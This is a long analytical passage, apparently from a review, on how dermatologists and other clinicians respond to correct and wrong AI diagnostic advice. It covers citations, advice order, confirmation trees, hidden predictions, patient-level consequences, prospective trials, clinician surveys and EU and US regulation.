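In the study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, physicians' resistance to wrong answers was 92% when the answer appeared unsupported and 34.8% when it appeared supported. They describe this as a fall, but the percentages come from different decisions, grouped by the physicians' own ratings, and don't measure a change in any physician's resistance. The study therefore shows an association between apparent support and switching.

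The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer and before giving their final one. A dermatologist who chose the right treatment but was unsure of it might find CORA's alternative plausible before reading any source. Her doubt may then make her more likely both to mark a passage as supportive and to change her answer, even if the passage had no influence on her. The instruction to judge the passages separately from the answer may have reduced this problem, but it couldn't remove it.

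The questions could also produce the pattern. Some wrong options are tempting because they are nearly right, and guidelines may contain sentences that seem to support them. Physicians might have abandoned their answers to those questions at a similar rate if CORA had shown no citations.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are observational. They propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. Random assignment would show whether the citation changes the physician's decision.

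Other research makes a causal effect plausible. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, cited by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, people trusted a language model's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. But the participants weren't experts, and people's trust ratings often don't match their behavior.

When a question asks for the best of several options, an accurate source can support a wrong answer. A guideline may correctly recommend a drug that is only the second-best choice for the patient in the question. Checking the citation would confirm the recommendation, and the physician would have to know about the better drug to reject the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues also argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, which is too strong for questions of this kind.

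Checking a citation is also not enough to verify a diagnosis made from a photograph. A system that called the dysplastic nevus a melanoma could cite a guideline that correctly lists asymmetry as a warning sign. The dermatologist could find that statement in the guideline, but she would still have to decide from the lesion itself whether its asymmetry meant melanoma.

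## Changing when and whether advice is shown

A clinic can also try to limit the harm from wrong advice without explaining the advice, so that clinicians don't have to see through a persuasive explanation. It can ask them to diagnose a lesion before they see the model's suggestion, combine their diagnosis with the model's without showing them the suggestion, hide doubtful predictions, or warn them where the model tends to fail.

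### Deciding before seeing the advice

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. A dermatologist who sees "melanoma, 93%" before she examines a lesion may start from that diagnosis and look for signs that fit it. If she writes down "nevus" first, she can compare her answer with the model's. But she can also anchor on her own answer, so deciding first may make her more likely to keep her diagnosis whether it is right or wrong.

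*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. To test the effect of order, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned lay people and primary care physicians to answer either before or after seeing the model's suggestion. Those who saw the suggestion first later reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

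The order made little difference to final accuracy. The two groups differed by 0.5 percentage points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, and chance could easily explain both differences. But the study had so few physicians that it could have missed a true difference of up to nine points among them.

According to the abstract, when the model was wrong, seeing its advice first did more harm to both lay people and physicians. The main evidence is the share of fully deferential participants, who got no answers right on the photographs that the model misjudged. Among lay people, this share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the model came first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the four displays. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, for those who saw written reasons. If the researchers divided the physicians evenly, each group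 had about 19 members, so that increase amounts to three or four people.

Wrong advice can do more harm even if overall accuracy doesn't change. Lay people saw 12 predictions, only two of them wrong, and anyone who became fully deferential lost one or two right answers on those two. If 8.4% of people did so and nothing else changed, accuracy on the photographs the model misjudged would fall by roughly four to eight points, but overall accuracy would fall by only about one.

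Whether the model was right changed lay people's accuracy far more than the order of its advice did. The results on order therefore don't support the lead author's claim, reported in Zewe's article, that how a recommendation is presented matters as much as whether it's correct.

Still, asking for the doctor's diagnosis first takes little effort, and Xu and colleagues recommend it. It may not always be possible. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive already convinced of an AI's diagnosis, and a doctor who hears that diagnosis before examining the lesion can't form a first opinion without knowing what the AI said.

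### Combining separate answers

A stricter approach never shows the clinician the model's answer. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, which works as follows:

1. A clinician diagnoses the lesion without seeing the model's prediction.
2. The model classifies the same lesion.
3. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
4. If they differ, a second clinician diagnoses the lesion independently, and her answer decides.

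Suppose a dermatologist thinks a lesion is a nevus and the model classifies it as a melanoma. The software sends the photograph to a colleague without showing her either diagnosis. If she also thinks it is a nevus, the lesion stays. If she thinks it is a melanoma, a surgeon removes it, even though the first dermatologist never changed his mind.

The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary advice on ten existing datasets, covering medical images, deepfakes, hotel reviews and other tasks. They combined unaided human answers with the model's to calculate what the tree would have produced. The tree was more accurate than ordinary advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

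This was because the second person in the tree accepted the model's right answers more often, not because they caught more of its mistakes. When the model was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, whereas people who received right advice that contradicted their own answer accepted it only 34% of the time. When the model was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, probably because the cases that mislead a model often mislead people too. People who had answered correctly themselves rejected wrong advice 80% of the time.

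The earlier example of an invented clinician shows how these rates combine. She and the model are both right on 60 lesions, only the model is right on 20, only she is right on 10, and both are wrong on the last 10.

| Procedure | Right at the end | Her right answers overruled or abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 70 | 0 |
| Advice, at the average rates | about 75 | 2 |
| Confirmation tree, at the average rates | about 79 | about 5 |
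| Always copying the model | 80 | 10 |

The tree produces about four more correct answers than advice does, but it more than doubles the number of cases in which the model's mistake overturns a correct first answer. It also can't fix the ten lesions on which the clinician and the model make the same mistake, because it accepts their shared answer without consulting anyone. An explanation at least gives the clinician something to question in those cases.

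At these average rates, the tree beats advice only if the model is right in at least 47% of its disagreements with the clinician. In the study by Maron and colleagues, the model was right in about 73%. Software that raises as many false alarms as the program Thomas and colleagues studied could fall below 47%, since dermatologists would often be right to disagree with it.

### Separating caution from judgment

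The researchers use signal detection theory to explain why advice did worse. It separates how well people tell right advice from wrong from how readily they accept advice of either kind. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts when she disagrees with the model, and F the share of wrong advice. Each share becomes a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Then:

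d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell right advice from wrong at all. A positive c means they tend to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

In the earlier invented example, the clinician's d′ is 0.84 with both displays, but c is 0.42 with Display A and −0.42 with Display B.

The average rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, which means they were also reluctant to take advice. The dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues had a d′ of only about 0.2. For comparison, someone who accepted 84% of the right advice and 16% of the wrong advice would have a d′ of 2.

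If explanations help people catch errors, they should raise d′. Four of the ten datasets included explanations, in 16 versions, and the researchers found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c compared with advice alone. The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three cases where it was worse came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a second person's opinion was little better than chance.

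### Results for skin lesions

Two of the ten sets came from dermatology. One came from the three-round reader study by Chanda and colleagues, and the other from an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which 20 dermatologists judged whether 24 lesions needed a biopsy.

| Comparison | Advantage of the tree | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda, prediction alone | 3.3 points | 1.0 to 5.7 |
| Chanda, prediction and explanation | about 3 points | 0.5 to 4.7 |
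| Vodrahalli, prediction alone | 4.7 points | −3.3 to 12.1 |

The gain on the Chanda data is larger than the 0.9 points that the explanation added in the original study. The tree also had a higher true positive rate than advice in all ten sets, which for skin lesions presumably means it caught more cancers. On this evidence, a clinic that cares mainly about overall accuracy would do better to keep the answers separate than to add the explanation.

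That comparison has two weaknesses. First, the tree brings in a second clinician for about a third of the lesions (33% in the Chanda data and 35% in the Vodrahalli data), while the clinician who receives advice works alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra opinion. Second, no clinician in these studies actually used the tree, and a doctor who knows that a model and perhaps a colleague will check her answer may be less careful.

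The Chanda data's breakdown of which dermatologists gain most is hard to trust. The tree beat advice by 8.4 points for the most accurate third of the clinicians and made no difference for the least accurate third. But each clinician read only about 14 different lesions, so some probably reached the top third by luck. That luck carries over to the tree's results, which reuse the same answers, but not to the results with advice, which came from a later round. Across all five sets in which the same people answered with and without advice, the pattern was reversed, and the tree's advantage was 8.0 points for the least accurate third and 1.9 for the most accurate.

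The researchers suggest saving the most skilled people for the second opinion, since the tree needs them only when the first person and the model disagree. In the same five sets, the tree with a strong second person beat advice by 17 points for weak performers and 5.6 points for strong ones. With a weak second person, it did one to three points worse than advice. Luck probably exaggerates these differences as well, but it makes sense to have a senior dermatologist settle disagreements between a trainee and the model.

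### Giving up the final decision

The tree's designers say that it preserves human control because at least one person independently chooses each final answer. But that person may not be the doctor who examined the patient. In the example of the invented clinician, a colleague would decide 30 of the 100 lesions, and the clinician would never have the chance to reconsider them.

This matters more in a clinic than in a reader study. The examining doctor may know that the mole has changed or that the patient's mother had melanoma, while her colleague may see only a photograph. She may also have to explain a decision she disagrees with to the patient. Clinics could relax the rule by letting her see the other two answers and decide for herself, but that would turn the tree back into advice.

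The tree also works best with only two possible answers. With seven diagnoses, as in the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, the two doctors and the model could give three different answers. The clinic would then need another rule, such as removing the lesion if any of the three answers was a cancer.

Xu and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the software asks for a second human opinion when the model's suggestion substantially changes the doctor's initial assessment. At the invented clinician's rates under Display B, this would send 21 lesions to a colleague, including five on which she had abandoned a right answer, and leave the other 79 to her. But doctors could still reject advice on their own, so this version would lose the tree's main benefit, which is making better use of right predictions.

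### Hiding doubtful predictions

In selective prediction, the software shows most of its predictions but hides those that seem likely to mislead, and tells the user when it hides one. Developers often assume that a clinician who sees no prediction will decide as she would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

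As in the team's earlier experiment with heat maps, the clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and decided which of the three possible causes, if any, to treat. They handled three cases alone, then six with a model that scored each condition separately. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the software replaced doubtful scores with a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood the message, including that the model's prediction for the condition could be either positive or negative.

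On decisions where the researchers had marked the model's score as potentially harmful, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the scores. Hiding the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy.

It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. When the model deferred, they were significantly more likely to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated than when they worked alone. This was especially true of clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. The missing score therefore affected their decisions, even though they had confirmed that it gave no information about the patient.

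One possible reason is that the clinicians could still see the other scores. A doctor who reads that pneumonia is likely, and that the model defers on heart failure, may settle for pneumonia. She may also find the lack of an alarm mildly reassuring. The cases without AI always came first, which could have contributed too.

The experiment probably overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden scores. Software used in a clinic can't choose this way, because the true diagnoses aren't known yet. Suppose a skin-lesion model gets 80 of 100 lesions right and hides its 25 least confident predictions, of which 12 are wrong and 13 right. The dermatologist still sees eight wrong predictions and loses 13 right ones.

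Software could decide whether to hide a prediction based on how closely the image resembles the model's training data, as well as on the model's confidence. Ventura and colleagues measured this resemblance with a reliability score from 0 to 100. One type of case in their experiment had a melanoma score of 98 but a reliability score of 11. A filter based only on confidence would show such a prediction, but one that also used the reliability score might hide it. This could be especially useful for rare diseases missing from the training data.

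### Would dermatologists miss more melanomas?

For skin lesions, the equivalent of a missed treatment is a melanoma that the doctor leaves in place. If dermatologists also take a hidden prediction as mild reassurance, selective prediction could lead them to remove fewer harmless moles but miss more cancers. The danger would be greatest for unusual melanomas, because a model's confidence is most likely to be low on those.

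The effect may be smaller in dermatology, for three reasons. A program that classifies a lesion as melanoma or nevus gives only one answer, so hiding it leaves no other prediction to accept. Dermatologists also tend to remove a lesion when in doubt, as Tschandl and colleagues found. The effect may also fade as clinicians gain experience with AI, judging by those who had used it before.

But dermatologists may learn to expect an alarm for every melanoma, and the absence of one would then reassure them more than it did the hospital clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues argue that developers should test selective prediction in each setting before treating it as a safety measure. For melanoma, software that hides a prediction could at least describe the lesion as unusual and recommend a second opinion, rather than show a neutral message, so that the lesion gets more scrutiny.

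### Warning users about weaknesses

Developers can also tell users in advance how a model fails. Ventura and colleagues tested such warnings on 418 people, a representative sample of the UK public rather than clinicians. Each participant received one of five introductions before looking at 15 lesions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. One introduction had no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth also demonstrated that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

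Only the fifth introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance. The set of 15 lesions each person saw explained much more of the variation than the introductions did. Ratings didn't become better calibrated as people went through the cases, but participants got no feedback on which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

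Even if a warning makes trust better calibrated, this experiment can't show that it helps people reject wrong advice. The participants didn't diagnose the lesions themselves, so the experiment couldn't measure whether they kept or abandoned correct diagnoses. They instead rated each prediction for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, and had trouble telling the three apart.

A general warning might just make people accept less advice, whether correct or incorrect, which would raise c without improving d′. If the warning changed the invented clinician's rates from those under Display B to those under Display A, she would keep more of her own right answers but get fewer lesions right overall.

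A warning about a specific kind of lesion could work better than a general one. The models that Anriot and colleagues tested often missed cancers on the hands and feet, and a dermatologist can easily see when a lesion is there. Suppose that ten of 100 lesions are on the hands or feet, and that the model is wrong on five of those and on 15 of the other 90. A dermatologist who always follows the model gets 80 right. If she follows it only on the other 90 and uses her own judgment to get seven of the ten right, she gets 82 right in total.

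Dermatologists might also discover such weaknesses themselves if they received feedback on the model's errors. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, physicians seem to have learned from feedback how far to trust their model in general, but in Maron and colleagues' study, feedback barely improved dermatologists' accuracy.

Learning where a model fails takes more examples than learning how often it fails. In the invented set of 100 lesions, a dermatologist would see 20 mistakes, five of them on hands and feet, and might not notice that only a tenth of the lesions were on those sites. A developer who has tested the model on thousands of images can tell her that it fails more often on hands and feet.

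## What uncaught errors mean for patients

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if it changes what the doctor does. The number of patients harmed depends on how common melanoma is and how doctors respond to advice.

### From reliance rates to missed melanomas

Suppose a group of clinicians examines 10,000 lesions, of which 200 are melanomas, and the model misses 20 of the melanomas. Working alone, the clinicians would have caught 12 of those 20. If they resist the model's wrong advice on 75% of those 12, they miss three, and if they resist it on only 50%, they miss six. They would have missed the other eight even without the model, so resistance makes no difference there.

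The model also finds melanomas that the clinicians would have missed. Suppose that, working alone, they would catch 144 of the 180 melanomas the model catches. Adding the 12 above gives 156 of 200, or 78%, close to the pooled sensitivity of dermatologists in the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues. If they follow the model's correct advice on half of the 36 that only the model catches, they will catch 18 more melanomas.

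The other 9,800 lesions are harmless. The model wrongly flags 1,960 of them, including 1,500 that the clinicians would have left alone. If clinicians resist 75% of the false alarms on those 1,500 lesions, the rest lead to 375 extra biopsies. If they resist 50%, the number rises to 750. The model also clears 1,000 harmless lesions that the clinicians would have biopsied. Clinicians seem slower to accept reassurance than alarms, but if they follow even 30% of this advice, 300 patients avoid a biopsy.

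| | Clinicians alone | Aid, 75% resistance | Aid, 50% resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas gained from right advice | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Melanomas lost to wrong advice | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Melanomas caught | 156 | 171 | 168 |
| Harmless lesions biopsied | 1,460 | 1,535 | 1,910 |

Clinicians find more melanomas with the aid at either level of resistance, but the number of biopsies changes much more. For each additional melanoma, they do five extra biopsies of harmless lesions at 75% resistance and about 38 at 50%.

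If nothing else changed, an explanation that raised resistance from 50% to 75% would prevent 375 biopsies and three missed melanomas. But if it worked by making clinicians more sceptical in general, they would also adopt less of the correct advice. If adoption on the 36 melanomas fell from 50% to below about 42%, the lower adoption would cause more missed melanomas than the extra resistance prevented.

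Scepticism about reassurance does less harm. A clinician who ignored every "benign" prediction would miss no melanomas because of wrong advice and would still catch all 18 extra melanomas found through correct alarms. She would give up only the 300 avoided biopsies. At 50% resistance, that is 50 extra biopsies for each of the six melanomas saved. Many doctors would probably accept that trade-off, but ignoring these predictions also removes the aid's main benefit for patients with harmless moles.

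The gains and losses fall on different patients, which the totals don't show. At 50% resistance, 18 patients have a melanoma found because of the aid, and six others have one missed that their doctor would have found without it.

### What changes in a clinic

Reader studies measure reliance under conditions that differ from those in a clinic, where melanoma is rarer. In the example, 20 of the model's 7,860 benign predictions are wrong, or one in 393. In a reader study with equal numbers of melanomas and nevi, one in nine of the same model's benign predictions would be wrong. A doctor who has seen hundreds of correct benign predictions in a row may check the next one less carefully than a study participant who sees a wrong one every few minutes. The doctor also gets little feedback, because most of the lesions she leaves in place are not biopsied.

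Melanoma can be much rarer than in the example. Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, in *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence for the diagnosis* (2023), studied two groups of lesions at hospitals in Australia and Austria. Of 172 suspicious lesions that doctors already planned to biopsy or remove, 84 were malignant. Of 5,696 lesions from the whole bodies of 66 high-risk patients, 18 were malignant. At that rate, 10,000 lesions would include about 32 cancers. If everything else in the example stayed in proportion, doctors using the aid with 50% resistance would catch about three cancers they would otherwise have missed, miss one they would otherwise have caught, and do more than 450 extra biopsies.

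A doctor in a clinic has more evidence than a photograph. She can feel whether the lesion is rough or raised, ask whether it has changed, and compare it with the patient's other moles. This evidence, which the model lacks, should help her resist wrong advice. It should also reduce the benefit of correct advice, since she makes fewer mistakes on her own. Reader studies may therefore overstate both the harm and the benefit of AI advice, although they could understate the harm if busy doctors look less closely than volunteers in an experiment.

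The doctor's decision is also different, because she has to choose whether to excise the lesion, monitor it or leave it, and her diagnosis may not determine that choice. Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, recorded the diagnoses that dermatologists at German university hospitals made while examining patients. In the test set, the dermatologists diagnosed 174 of 653 melanomas as something else. A reader study would count those as missed cancers, but surgeons removed all 174 because every lesion in the study had looked suspicious enough to excise.

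Monitoring is harder to score because a melanoma that the doctor photographs again after three months may still be removed fairly early, whereas one she dismisses may not come to her attention again for years. Menzies and colleagues scored monitoring once as equivalent to dismissing the lesion and once, for malignant lesions, as equivalent to a biopsy. Their best management software did 0.4 percentage points worse than trainee doctors under the first rule and 0.4 points better under the second.

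### Trials with patients

Prospective studies include lesions closer to those doctors see every day. But most of them compared doctors with software instead of showing doctors the software's advice, so they couldn't measure how well doctors resist wrong advice.

Heinlein and colleagues made that kind of comparison. The dermatologists didn't see the model's output or any explanation, so the study can't show how they would respond to wrong advice, but it does show how many patients such advice could affect. The model was an ensemble of 90 networks that averaged its predictions over six photographs of each lesion. Subtracting the published totals gives the following breakdown.

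| | Melanomas | Other lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 458 | 545 |
| Only the model right | 144 | 73 |
| Only the dermatologist right | 21 | 215 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 85 |

The dermatologists could have lost at most 21 correct melanoma diagnoses to wrong advice, while correct advice could have added as many as 144. For the other lesions, the model's false alarms could have reversed as many as 215 correct diagnoses, while its correct advice could have fixed at most 73 mistakes.

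Heinlein and colleagues report that the dermatologist, the model or both recognised 95.4% of the melanomas and 90.7% of the other lesions. They argue that patients could therefore benefit more from the two working together than from either alone. But to reach those figures, a dermatologist would have to know in every disagreement whether they or the model was right. At the rates Maron and colleagues measured (46% adoption and 61% resistance), the dermatologists in the German hospitals would have recognised about 82% of the melanomas and 77% of the other lesions. Their balanced accuracy would have risen from 78% to about 80%, the same as the model alone.

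The dermatologists' confidence was a better guide than in the study by Maron and colleagues. On the 425 lesions where they felt most certain, their balanced accuracy was 90%, compared with 82% for the model. The model did better on lesions where their confidence was in the lowest three of five ratings. This seems to support Tschandl and colleagues' suggestion that experts should ignore the aid when they feel sure. But among the 259 melanomas in those 425 lesions, the model recognised about 244 and the dermatologists about 227. Ignoring the model on these lesions would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed melanomas.

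The model's errors also varied by hospital. At one, it correctly cleared only a third of the harmless lesions, compared with about two-thirds elsewhere. Heinlein and colleagues suggest that the hospital's patients were older and had larger and less pigmented lesions. The sample there was small, with 27 lesions that weren't melanomas, but doctors at such a hospital would have to reject far more false alarms than they would expect from the model's average performance.

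#### A trial in which dermatologists saw the score

In *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (Winkler and colleagues, 2023), dermatologists did see the model's output. Twenty-two dermatologists examined 188 patients at two centres and found 228 suspicious lesions, 38 of them melanomas and 190 nevi. For each lesion, the dermatologist estimated the chance of malignancy and decided whether to do nothing, monitor it or excise it. A commercial program, Moleanalyzer Pro, then returned a malignancy score between 0 and 1, and the dermatologist could revise both the estimate and the decision.

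| | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised | 32 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Nevi called malignant | 53 of 190 | 31 of 190 |
| Nevi to be excised | 104 of 190 | 84 of 190 |

Patients stood to benefit from fewer missed melanomas and 20 fewer operations on harmless moles (nevi). The dermatologists had planned to excise about twice as many nevi as they had called malignant, which again shows how much treatment decisions can differ from diagnoses.

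The trial's abstract describes a score but mentions no explanation, and it gives no separate result for wrong advice. Part of that result can be worked out from counts that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues compiled. The program alone recognised 31 of the 38 melanomas, so it called the other seven benign. The dermatologists' final diagnosis was right for all seven.

Seven lesions are too few to show that a wrong score rarely leads dermatologists to abandon a correct diagnosis. Even if they had started with the right answer on all seven and kept it, the 95% interval for how often they resist such errors would run from about 65% to 100%. Some of the program's scores may also have been just under the 0.5 threshold, which a careful doctor wouldn't find very reassuring. For the nevi, the published counts don't show how many right answers the dermatologists abandoned because of false alarms.

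The perfect score for melanomas may also be an overestimate. The reference diagnosis came from a tissue examination for only 125 of the 228 lesions, and from follow-up and expert consensus for the rest. A slow-growing melanoma that both the doctor and the program considered harmless could have been left in place and counted as a nevus. Some of the improvement may also come from taking a second look at each lesion.

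This was the only study of aided dermatologists in the results of Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues. Their text gives the dermatologists' sensitivity with AI support as 91.9%, but that appears to be the balanced accuracy, since their chart shows that the dermatologists recognised all 38 melanomas. Another study they reviewed, by Marchetti and colleagues, also assessed dermatologists with AI support but reported only the area under the curve, which can't show how many cancers the dermatologists missed.

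#### Trials that compared doctors with software

Menzies and colleagues compared two programs with specialists and trainees but reported no group of doctors who used the programs' output. The study therefore did not test explanations or whether doctors would resist wrong advice. The newer program correctly diagnosed 127 of the 172 suspicious lesions, about the same as the specialists (125) and far more than the trainees (90).

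In *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the trial, Matin and Dinnes (2023) note that the specialists recognised 34 of 55 melanomas and the program 28. This difference matters to patients, but it doesn't show in the overall totals because the program recognised more nevi. They also point out that the trial didn't evaluate how the wrong diagnoses would have affected treatment.

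The older program had beaten experts in a large online reader study, but in the clinic it was 11.6 percentage points less accurate than the specialists. According to counts compiled by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, it labelled only 9 of the 55 melanomas correctly. Some of the other 46 may have received another label that would still lead to removal. Even so, a dermatologist who trusted the program because of the reader study would have expected far fewer mistakes than it made.

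The newer program was also worse than specialists at deciding how to manage lesions, by about half a percentage point, or roughly 28 decisions over 5,696 lesions. Harald Kittler, one of the researchers, said in Technology Networks' *AI Can Diagnose Skin Cancer as Reliably as Medical Experts, Study Suggests* that the software tended to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would. He warned that using it uncritically would produce too many false positives.

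A newer Australian trial, *Improving Skin cancer Management with ARTificial Intelligence (SMARTI)* (Felmingham, MacNamara and colleagues, 2022), was meant to go further by comparing specialist care before and after doctors received a model's advice. An account of the trial by the limbic, a medical news site, covers 743 lesions from 214 adults at two Melbourne clinics. In the comparison it describes, a dermatologist and later a teledermatologist recorded their decisions without knowing the model's answer, so that comparison can't show how explanations or wrong advice affect doctors' decisions either.

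| Trial | Did clinicians see the output? | Explanation | Analysis of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinlein and colleagues | No | None | None |
| Winkler and colleagues | Yes, after a first decision | None mentioned in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Menzies and colleagues | No aided group reported | None | None |
| SMARTI, as reported by the limbic | No | None | None |

In *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, Carson, Fleming and colleagues used public data from 24 NHS trusts in England that had introduced AI to sort urgent skin referrals. They found no consistent drop in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis; the share fell at some trusts and rose at others. Waiting times don't measure missed cancers, but the result suggests that accurate software may not improve care.

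Groh and colleagues' results for primary care physicians suggest that wrong advice might do more harm to patients with dark skin, but none of these trials can settle the question. Menzies and colleagues included only patients with lighter skin types, and Heinlein and colleagues had just six patients with the two darkest types.

### What Australian clinicians want to know

Doctors who have to answer for these mistakes are cautious about the software. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees. About a quarter were willing to trust AI for diagnosing skin cancer, and 39% were unwilling. Most of the others had no firm view or felt they lacked the experience to judge.

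The figures are the shares of survey respondents who rated each item as essential or highly important to know before they could trust such a tool.

| Information | Share |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and other performance figures | 91% |
| Limitations | 90% |
| The data and populations behind the tool | 82% |
| Intended purpose | 81% |
| Benefits | 78% |

All five items describe the tool as a whole, but respondents also cared about individual predictions. Of the respondents, 56.5% were highly concerned about not understanding how AI had reached its answer, nearly as many as the 59.3% who worried about inaccurate diagnoses.

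Just over half of them also said that a tool supporting a dermatologist's diagnosis should be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist. The best model in Anriot and colleagues' test would probably not meet that standard, since it scored slightly below the average for doctors with more than ten years of experience.

Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents had also never used AI for clinical work. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues interviewed 30 people with more experience with AI. They were 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers (technicians trained to photograph and screen skin). Most came from Australia and New Zealand, and 25 had used AI tools for detecting melanoma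 in their work or in research.

Many of the dermatologists preferred to make their own decision first and then check it with AI, but some described the check mainly as a source of reassurance. One said, "Whenever I think something's benign, AI reassures my decision." That reassurance is dangerous if both the dermatologist and the AI have missed a melanoma. Another dermatologist took a safer approach and said she would remove a lesion if she still suspected it after AI called it benign.

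The clinicians also saw a dilemma about who should use these tools. Beginners have the most to gain from accurate advice but may not recognise its mistakes, while experts are better placed to recognise them but often felt they didn't need the advice. One dermatologist had expected AI to help inexperienced users most but had come to believe the opposite, because judging when to ignore it takes confidence and experience. One melanographer said she had relied on AI most when she was new to the job.

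Several clinicians wanted to know more about how a model reaches its decisions because it doesn't use the patient's history or the feel of the lesion. One dermatologist asked for details of the training data, the photographs and the model's limitations, along with evidence from her own patients. The evidence from her patients would show her how often the model fails in her clinic. Heinlein and colleagues found differences between hospitals, which suggest that this rate may be quite different from the model's average.

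### What the rules require

Heinlein and colleagues write that EU standards for transparency require AI to be explainable. The EU AI Act, the main EU law on artificial intelligence, is less demanding. The Act treats medical software as high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess the software. Lenoir, Ferrera and colleagues list Moleanalyzer Pro as a class IIa device in *Explainable AI in Dermatology*, and devices in that class need such an assessment.

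Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly and override it. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to come with instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a dermatologist could receive a well-documented score with no heat map or list of signs. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the list doesn't include medical devices in general.

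The duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Some researchers also claim that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires algorithmic decisions to be interpretable. Legal scholars dispute this. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and related articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in them. The phrase "right to an explanation" doesn't appear in these articles, but a recital, which isn't binding by itself, mentions a right to an explanation of such decisions. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the case for this right by ruling that people can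 demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated credit assessment.

With a decision aid, a doctor makes the final decision, so Article 22 wouldn't normally apply. But in 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, Article 22 might cover a decision aid in a clinic where automation bias leads doctors to copy the model nearly every time. Even then, the right would belong to the patient, and an explanation that satisfied it might not help a doctor notice an error.

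In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore regulate a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions for diagnosis as a device, regardless of how good its explanations are.

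The FDA authorised DermaSensor, an AI device for skin cancer, in January 2024. The device measures how light scatters in the lesion rather than analysing photographs, and its intended users are doctors who aren't dermatologists. Its authorisation is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would judge a heat map or a list of dermoscopic signs.

None of these provisions requires a developer to prove that clinicians catch the model's errors. Article 14 comes closest, since doctors can't oversee a system properly if they never notice its mistakes. But it doesn't set a minimum for how well doctors must resist the model's errors or require a reader study, so a developer might try to comply by training doctors and warning them about automation bias. Matin and Dinnes describe a more basic concern, that regulators have approved medical AI without requiring any prospective data.

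Approval of a product also doesn't mean anyone has tested its explanations. Moleanalyzer Pro belongs to a product line that offers heat maps, but Lenoir and colleagues found no public detail on which explanations its certification covers and little on whether anyone had validated them. They found the regulatory status of DermEngine's similar-case search unclear too. A dermatologist who sees either kind of explanation in a commercial product can't assume it has helped other doctors reject a wrong prediction.
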